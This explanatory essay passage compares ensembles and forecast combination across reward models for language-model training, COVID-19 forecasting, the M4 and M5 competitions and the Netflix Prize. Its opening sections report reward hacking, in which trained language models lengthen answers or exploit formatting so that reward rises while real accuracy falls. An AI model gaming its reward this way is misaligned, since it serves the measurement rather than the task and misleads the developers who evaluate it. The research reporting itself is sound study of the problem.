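In a simplified model, a feature that a share p of the training runs learn gets weight p in an ordinary ensemble and p² in a network made by averaging the runs' parameters. A quirk that one run in five learns therefore gets weight 0.2 in the ensemble and 0.04 in the averaged network. A preference for long summaries that every run learns gets weight 1 in both, so Ramé and colleagues expect it to survive averaging.

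The extra computation an ensemble needs depends on how developers use it. After reinforcement learning, users run only the language model, so the reward models add no computation. With best-of-64, five reward models have to score 64 answers to every question, which means 320 reward-model runs instead of 64. Pre-training each member separately takes the most computation, and it worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

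Some variants use less compute because the members share most of their parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output layers, and this model reached about the same gold score as three complete models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of small add-on parameter sets (LoRA) resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers.

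### Tests on newer models

If a shared pre-training run causes shared errors, combining reward models from different developers should help. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tried something close to this. Four language models from different families, including the one being trained, judged solutions to grade-school maths problems, and the reward was the average of their log-probabilities of answering "Yes". The reward was smoother than with a single judge, and accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the average reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The problems have known answers, so the fall can't come from errors in measuring accuracy. The judges were general language models, and specially trained reward models might do better.

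A larger reward model is an alternative to an ensemble. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores on a chat benchmark mainly by making answers longer. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable and style-adjusted scores on the benchmark were higher.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained model?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built one with 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must pick the one good answer among four. They tested 113 reward models on it and then used each for best-of-16 sampling on seven other tasks. Across the models, the average score on the benchmark and the average score on the seven tasks had a correlation of 0.87.

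The results differed when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train a language model with reinforcement learning. The benchmark identified the poor reward models, but the decent ones, which scored from 49.8 to 68.5, produced about equally good language models. Several top-scoring reward models hardly improved the language model because they were built from a different base model than the language model was. The results probably differ from those for best-of-16 mostly because reinforcement learning produces new answers, while best-of-16 chooses among answers the unchanged language model already gives. The comparison may also understate over-optimisation, since Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run. They advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model.

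*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that explain their judgement before giving it. Their accuracies on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points. Both rewards rose steadily during training, but the language model trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. When RRM-32B chose the right answer on HelpSteer3, one of the benchmarks, its explanation disagreed with a reference explanation 59% of the time, against 40% for Qwen3-14B. RRM-32B had often relied on superficial features such as formatting.

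Lai and colleagues therefore proposed counting a judgement as correct only if both the choice and the explanation are right. Across their reward models, this score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained language model, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy. The comparison seems to cover only about seven reward models, one of which had the collapse, so the correlations are uncertain, but another result does not depend on them. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model for plain accuracy raised its score on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the language model trained against it averaged 57.6 on eight tests, down from 58.1 with the original reward model. Training the reward model on explanations as well raised the average to 59.7.

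*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models' scores on its benchmark had rank correlations of 0.26 (best-of-n) and 0.37 (reinforcement learning) with the quality of the resulting language model. The correlations for two rival benchmarks were between 0.03 and 0.14. All these values are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the paper compared only six reward models. With six, even a correlation of 0.8 could easily be due to chance.

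## Forecasts and recommenders in use: accuracy after the event and the cost of combining

The researchers in the experiments above already had the target outcomes, so they could change a method after seeing its score and run it again. A team that publishes a forecast of next month's deaths cannot do this. If a new variant of the virus arrives in the meantime, the shift is real and nobody could have tuned a method to it. Forecasting competitions come close to this situation, because although their data are historical, the organisers hide the outcomes until contestants have submitted their predictions.

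### The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Universities, companies, agencies and individuals sent it weekly forecasts of reported deaths for the next four weeks, and later of reported cases too. Every week the Hub combined them into an ensemble, which the CDC used in its official communications. By May 2022 its archive held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

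A forecast for one state and week consists of several quantiles. If a team gives 500 as its 97.5% quantile, it puts the chance of more than 500 deaths at 2.5%. For a quantile q at level τ and an outcome y, the weighted interval score charges

2(1 − τ)(q − y) if y ≤ q, and 2τ(y − q) if y > q,

and then averages the charges over all quantiles. With a 97.5% quantile of 500, the charge is 5 if 400 people die and 195 if 600 people die. A team therefore loses a little for wide intervals and a lot for intervals that miss. For the median, the charge is simply the absolute error.

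Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models' forecasts of deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. They scored each model relative to a baseline that predicts deaths will stay at last week's level, and adjusted the scores because teams did not all forecast the same weeks and places. Lower scores are better.

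| Forecast | Relative score | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| OliverWyman-Navigator | 0.72 | 82% |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 0.75 | 52% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| Least accurate model | 3.17 | 87% |

Seventeen other models beat the baseline and nine did not. The ensemble was only slightly more accurate than the best two individual models, so someone who had used UMass-MechBayes throughout would have done almost as well. But identifying that model requires scores from the whole period, so choosing it this way is oracle selection. Different models led in different phases of the pandemic, and only the ensemble and UMass-MechBayes were among the top three in three of the four phases.

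The ensemble ranked first for a particular state and week less often than any other model. With more than twenty models, one of them is usually closer to the outcome than a forecast from the middle of the group. But the ensemble was the only model that ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time, and the only one that beat the baseline in every location.

The ensemble did worst when the trend was changing. Most models predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, so the ensemble did too. Its worst week for four-week forecasts was in early December 2020, when 15 of 26 other models beat it. During the waves in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. Combining forecasts cannot remove an error that most of them share, and the same was true of the reward models that all overrated long answers.

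The comparison has some limitations. Teams joined late, dropped out or changed their models, and Cramer and colleagues included only models with enough submissions. The Hub also switched from a mean to a median for combining forecasts in July 2020.

### Why the Hub took the median

Some forecasts were wildly wrong because of a software error or a strange data point. In February 2021, for example, Ohio reported a large backlog of deaths in one week, and some models treated it as a surge. The resulting forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude.

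If five models predict 300, 310, 320, 330 and 30,000 deaths, their mean is 6,252 and their median is 320. The Hub took the median at each quantile level, so its 97.5% quantile was the median of all the teams' 97.5% quantiles. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) found in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* that the mean and median scored about the same in most weeks, but that the mean occasionally failed badly.

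The absolute error of a mean forecast never exceeds its members' average absolute error, whatever the shift, but that of a median can. If three models predict 100, 100 and 200 deaths and 200 people die, the median is off by 100 while the members are off by 67 on average. This matters at the start of a wave, when sometimes only one or two models predict the rise and the median misses it. Ray and colleagues also considered removing outlying forecasts before combining the rest, but an automatic filter could remove the same few models.

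### Weights from past performance

The Hub could also give more weight to models with a good record. Ray and colleagues tested many ways of doing this and settled on the following procedure, which they repeated every week:

1. Score each model relative to the baseline over the previous 12 weeks, and keep the ten best.
2. Give each of the ten a weight proportional to exp(−θ · score), and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
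3. Choose the θ that would have produced the best ensemble forecasts over those 12 weeks.
4. At each quantile level, take the weighted median of the ten forecasts.

If θ is 0, all ten models get the same weight. If θ is 5, a model with a score of 0.6 gets 7.4 times the weight of a model with a score of 1.0. If θ is very large, nearly all the weight goes to the model with the best recent score.

They developed these methods through April 2021, then fixed their settings and evaluated them on forecasts made from May 2021 to March 2022.

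| Period and place | Deaths | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Development, US | weighted median better | weighted median better |
| Fixed settings, US | weighted median better | equal median better |
| Fixed settings, Europe | equal median better | equal median better |

The development phase was a kind of source validation for combination methods, and for case forecasts it led to the wrong choice. On US cases, the weighted median's average score was much worse than the equal median's, by about 2,400 cases per week.

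In July 2021, during the Delta wave, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the Hub that predicted rapid growth in cases, and for a while it had by far the best scores. The ensemble gave it more weight as those scores came in. But the model kept predicting growth when the wave was about to recede, and within a few weeks it had the worst scores of all. Much the same happened with JHUAPL-Bucky during the Omicron wave in January 2022. The scores also arrive late, because a four-week forecast can't be fully scored until four weeks have passed. A forecast made last week can be scored only on its first week.

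The models' relative performance was much more stable for deaths. Reported cases rise before deaths do, so a model that used case data well could anticipate a turn in deaths, and a few models did so consistently. There is no comparably reliable early sign for cases. The models with the best recent record on cases often just extended the current trend, and giving them more weight made the ensemble overshoot the peaks even further.

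In January 2022, Ray and colleagues tried capping the weight of any one model. A cap of 0.2 or 0.3 considerably improved the scores for case forecasts, mostly near the peaks. A cap of 0.1, which gives the ten models equal weight, did not help. The Hub adopted a cap of 0.3, but the researchers stress that they chose it after seeing the outcomes, so its good results are not a prospective test.

In Europe, the problem was probably missing forecasts. About half of the models there covered only a few countries, so in many places an ensemble restricted to the ten best had only a handful of members, while the equal median used every model available.

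Health departments also revise their figures, which makes it harder to test such forecasts on past data. Ray and colleagues fitted their weights to the figures available at the time, because weights fitted to corrected figures can look much better than they would have been in use.

### Later seasons and other diseases

*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* compares forecasts of hospital admissions from 26 teams. The FluSight ensemble ranked second in accuracy in the first season and fifth in the second. Six of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season, and 12 of 18 did in the second. A user who picked a single model at random would therefore have run a considerable risk of doing worse than the baseline.

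*Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) reports average interval scores for hospital admissions. For COVID-19, the ensemble scored 14.6, a naive forecast 24.8 and an improved version of the paper's own model 19.6. For influenza, the ensemble scored 19.6, the naive forecast 22.3 and the plain version of the paper's model 30. The ensemble improved on the naive forecast by 41% for COVID-19 but only 12% for influenza. These two figures come from different periods and numbers of forecasts, so they do not show that influenza is inherently harder to predict.

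The CDC continued to use an untrained ensemble, which weights the teams' influenza forecasts without regard to their past performance. According to *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026), this ensemble was used in all three seasons from 2022–23 to 2024–25, with about 30 teams contributing.

### The forecast combination puzzle

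Economists had noticed long before the pandemic that a simple average of forecasts is hard to beat. In 2004, James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) quotes them describing it as the repeated finding that "simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods". This is a puzzle because a method that chooses weights could choose equal ones, so the best weights can never do worse than a simple average.

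The usual answer is that users do not know the best weights and have to estimate them. Suppose two forecasts have errors that average zero, and a combination gives weight w to the first and 1 − w to the second. Its expected squared error is

V(w) = V(w*) + (w − w*)² · D

where w* is the best weight and D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. Equal weights always cost an extra (½ − w*)² · D. If the user estimates the weight by least squares from n past outcomes, with normally distributed errors, the extra cost is on average V(w*)/(n − 2).

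For example, if the two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.2 and a covariance of 0.8, the best weight on the first is 2/3.

| Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Better forecast alone | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 0.95 |
| Weights estimated from 12 past outcomes | 1.03 |
| Weights estimated from 58 past outcomes | 0.95 |
| Weights estimated from 200 past outcomes | 0.94 |
| Best weights, if someone knew them | 0.93 |

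The estimated weights need 58 past outcomes to match equal weights, and with more they can gain at most 0.017. Many economic series have one outcome per quarter, so 58 outcomes would take more than 14 years. With ten forecasts there are nine weights to estimate, and the loss from estimating them is roughly nine times as large.

*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises a 2009 argument by Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis that a simple average can beat estimated weights when the best weights are close to equal. Gerda Claeskens and colleagues added in 2016 that estimated weights are random. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), they showed that combining unbiased forecasts with such weights can produce a forecast that is biased and has a higher variance than fixed weights would give. The bias can arise because the weights and the forecasts depend on the same past data.

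Estimation error probably explains little of what happened with COVID-19 cases. Ray and colleagues estimated a single number, θ, from 12 weeks of forecasts in about 50 states, which leaves much less room for noise than estimating nine free weights would. But w* changed from week to week. When they calculated afterwards which weights would have been best in each week, one week's best weights indicated little about the next week's. More data cannot fix that, just as more source images could not fix the choice between the two roadside predictors. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* also lists such instability among the likely causes of the puzzle in economics.

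*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) suggests that some of the puzzle comes from how researchers test for differences between combinations. Two combinations of the same models share those models' errors, and noise from fitting the models can hide a real difference made by the weights. A study that finds no significant gain from better weights may therefore have had little chance of detecting one.

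### M4: combinations on 100,000 series

In the M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis began in 1982, contestants forecast large numbers of time series. The fourth, M4, had 100,000 series, from yearly to hourly. Its benchmark was the average of the forecasts from three simple statistical methods. *The M4 Competition* (2018), the organisers' first report, found that 12 of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. None of the six entries that used only machine learning beat the benchmark.

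The winner combined a neural network with a classical smoothing method, and its error was almost 10% lower than the benchmark's. The runner-up combined seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, using weights learned by an algorithm. The algorithm learned from a huge number of series at once, so the estimation error that spoils weights fitted to a single short series would have been much smaller, which may explain why learned weights did well here despite the puzzle. Even so, they were not much more accurate than simple weights. The organisers' later account of M5 describes both leading methods as about as accurate as a plain median of four statistical forecasts.

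### M5: choosing which forecast to submit

*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes a contest to forecast the daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores over 28 days. Forecasts for the 30,490 product–store series had to add up to the totals for departments, stores and states, which the organisers also scored. For almost three months, contestants could upload forecasts for one 28-day period and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The organisers then released the sales for that period and asked for forecasts of the next 28 days, this time without showing scores. Each team had to choose one submission to count.

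The 5,507 teams had to choose among candidate predictors. The table shows how many beat three benchmarks with the submission that counted, and how many would have with their best upload.

| Benchmark | Chosen submission | Best submission in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 2,666 | 3,510 |
| Repeat the last season's values | 1,972 | 2,685 |
| Exponential smoothing (the best benchmark) | 415 | 672 |

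Of the teams with a forecast that beat the best benchmark, 257 (38%) were judged on a different one. Makridakis and colleagues suspect that misleading validation scores were the cause. Some of the gap between a team's best forecast and the one it was judged on is inevitable, because picking the best forecast in hindsight is oracle selection, and the best of several noisy scores benefits from luck. Teams that repeatedly adjusted their forecasts in response to the leaderboard would also have fitted them partly to chance features of that one period. If a team made no choice, the system used its submission with the best leaderboard score.

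Besides using the leaderboard, the top four teams tested their models on several successive 28-day periods, training only on the days before each one. With 1,941 days of data, the last four such periods begin on days 1,830, 1,858, 1,886 and 1,914. This method imitates the real task much more closely than random folds would.

YeonJun Im, an undergraduate who won the contest, looked at both the average and the spread of the errors over these periods. One type of model used its own forecasts for earlier days as inputs for later ones. It was more accurate on average than the other type, but less stable. He averaged the two types' forecasts with equal weights instead of choosing between them.

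| Place | Models built | Models averaged in each forecast | Improvement on best benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 6 | 22.4% |
| 2 | 50 | 5 | 21.3% |
| 3 | 43 | 43 | 20.2% |
| 4 | 40 | 1 | 20.1% |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 20.1% |

The top three teams all used equal weights. The fifth-placed team used seven models, one for each department, validated them on 500 randomly chosen days, and came within 2.3 points of the winner. A team could therefore do well without a large ensemble or validation on successive periods. The teams also differed in their inputs, loss functions and adjustments, so the table does not isolate the effect of averaging.

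The evidence on validation is also limited because the organisers obtained descriptions of only 17 of the top 50 methods and know very little about the thousands of teams below them. If the less successful teams also validated on successive periods, the practice would not explain the winners' success.

The top 50 teams improved on the best benchmark by 40% on average for total sales, but by only about 3% for single products. The forecasts a store would use to decide how much of a product to order were thus barely better than those from a simple smoothing method.

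### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its members' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Cinematch had a root mean squared error of about 0.95 on a scale of one to five stars, so contestants had to reach about 0.86. According to Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, a public leaderboard showed each team's error on one set of ratings, while a second set, whose scores only Netflix knew, decided the prize.

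Stacking was the main tool in the Netflix Prize. *BellKor ensemble for recommendations* (2007), a blog post about the leading team, describes an early entry that combined 107 sets of predictions by linear regression. The best entries passed an improvement of 8.5% within 18 months, but the remaining 1.5 points needed to reach 10% took more than another year. BellKor won in 2009, submitting its entry 20 minutes before the only other team to reach 10%, as IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won* reports. The winning blend contained hundreds of models.

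Netflix put two of the contestants' methods into service. One was matrix factorisation, which describes every member and every film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The other was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple neural network that learns which ratings tend to occur together. Their errors were 0.8914 and 0.8990 respectively, and a linear blend of the two reached 0.88. The blend improved on Cinematch by more than 7%, about three quarters of the gain that won the prize.

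The two methods had an average mean squared error of about 0.801, and their blend had an error of about 0.774. If the blend weighted them equally, the ambiguity decomposition gives a diversity of 0.027, which means that their predictions typically differed by about a third of a star. This modest disagreement was enough to make the blend more accurate than either method.

Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million* quotes Netflix's explanation that even the two methods it chose needed a lot of work. They were built for 100 million ratings, but Netflix had more than 5 billion, and they could not adapt as members added new ratings. Engineers solved both problems, and the two methods were still in use in 2012. Netflix also tested some of the other methods offline, but decided that their extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort".

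Meanwhile, the task had changed. Members who ordered DVDs chose films several days ahead and might rate them afterwards. Members who stream choose a film to watch immediately and can switch to another after five minutes, which Netflix can observe without asking for a rating. Amatriain and Basilico (2012), who worked at the company, note in *Netflix Recommendations* that both the service and its recommendations had changed since Netflix announced the contest. The hidden test set could protect the contest from teams that tuned their models to the leaderboard, but it could not ensure that star ratings would remain the most useful thing to predict.

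The decision shows only that Netflix judged the extra accuracy from combining hundreds of methods instead of two not worth the engineering effort. It isn't evidence that ensembles are impractical, since the company did deploy a blend. Netflix published no figures for the effort or the value of the extra accuracy, so nobody outside the company can check its judgment.

### What combining costs in service

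The cost of a combined predictor has several parts, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Cost | When the user pays it | Evidence from these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Training every member, in every fold | at the start and at each retraining | measured run times, estimated dollars |
| Running every member | at each prediction | estimated dollars |
| Engineering and maintenance | at the start and whenever a member or data source changes | reported without figures |
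| Delay | at each prediction | hardly any measurements |

For M4, the organisers reran most of the methods on standard hardware. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) gives running times of 12 seconds for the simplest method (repeating the last value), 6 days for the winner and 32 days for the runner-up. The runner-up took about 28 seconds per series, which would matter little to a company with a few hundred series, but one with millions of products would need many machines.

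Training time also depends on how often a user validates. If Im refitted each of his 220 models for each of four test periods, he needed 880 fits before the final 220. Makridakis and colleagues do not report how long any of the winning M5 methods took, but they warn that companies may need millions of forecasts a week and will not adopt a method that makes this too expensive.

*The cost of ensembling* (2025) estimates the cost of forecasting retail sales with ten models and various ensembles of them. The table gives some of its estimates, in dollars, for the VN1 dataset, depending on how often the user retrains the models.

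| Method | Every period | Every 4th period | Every 52nd period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 15,234 | 4,292 | 1,099 |
| Random forest | 1,605,768 | 398,954 | 38,865 |
| Simple neural network (MLP) | 62,102 | 21,149 | 8,891 |
| Forecasting network (NBEATSx) | 80,337 | 27,179 | 11,277 |
| Ensemble of two models | 142,439 | 48,328 | 20,167 |

The ensemble costs the same as the two neural networks together, to within a dollar, so those are presumably its members, and combining their outputs adds almost nothing to the cost. Cost depends more on which models a user includes than on how many, since the random forest alone accounts for 62% of the combined cost of all ten models when the user retrains them every period.

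As retraining becomes rarer, the ensemble's cost in the table falls towards about $18,000, which is probably the cost of producing the forecasts. If so, forecasting makes up about an eighth of the bill for a user who retrains every period. A user can therefore save much more by retraining less often than by dropping one of the two networks. The ensemble retrained every fourth period costs less than either network alone retrained every period. The loss of accuracy from retraining less often depends on how quickly the target shifts.

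*Ensembles at Any Cost?* (2026), which measures the energy use of recommender systems, points out that training and scoring each additional member uses more energy, even when the members' predictions are highly correlated and the gain in accuracy is therefore small. The most energy-efficient ensembles in its experiments combined only a few of the best models. This fits the Netflix figures, where the first two methods accounted for most of the gain in accuracy.

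Laboratory benchmarks keep an ensemble's members fixed, so they cannot measure the work of maintaining it. The Forecast Hub gives some idea of that work. LNQ-ens1, the model behind much of the trained ensemble's early success on cases, stopped submitting in June 2021, and the weight moved to Karlen-pypm just before the Delta wave. In all, 31 different models passed through the ten places in the ensemble for cases, and 34 through those in the ensemble for deaths. Someone had to check every week that the files were complete and the quantiles in order. In a company, the same people would also have to keep all the member models running. The 2007 blog post on BellKor warned that even a new sample of Netflix ratings might force the team to redo most of its tuning.

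Delay matters most where a user is waiting for an answer, as with film recommendations, but Netflix's account gives no response times. A forecaster can wait longer, but the M4 runner-up's method would take 32 days to run on a single standard machine, longer than the 28-day period that M5 contestants had to forecast.
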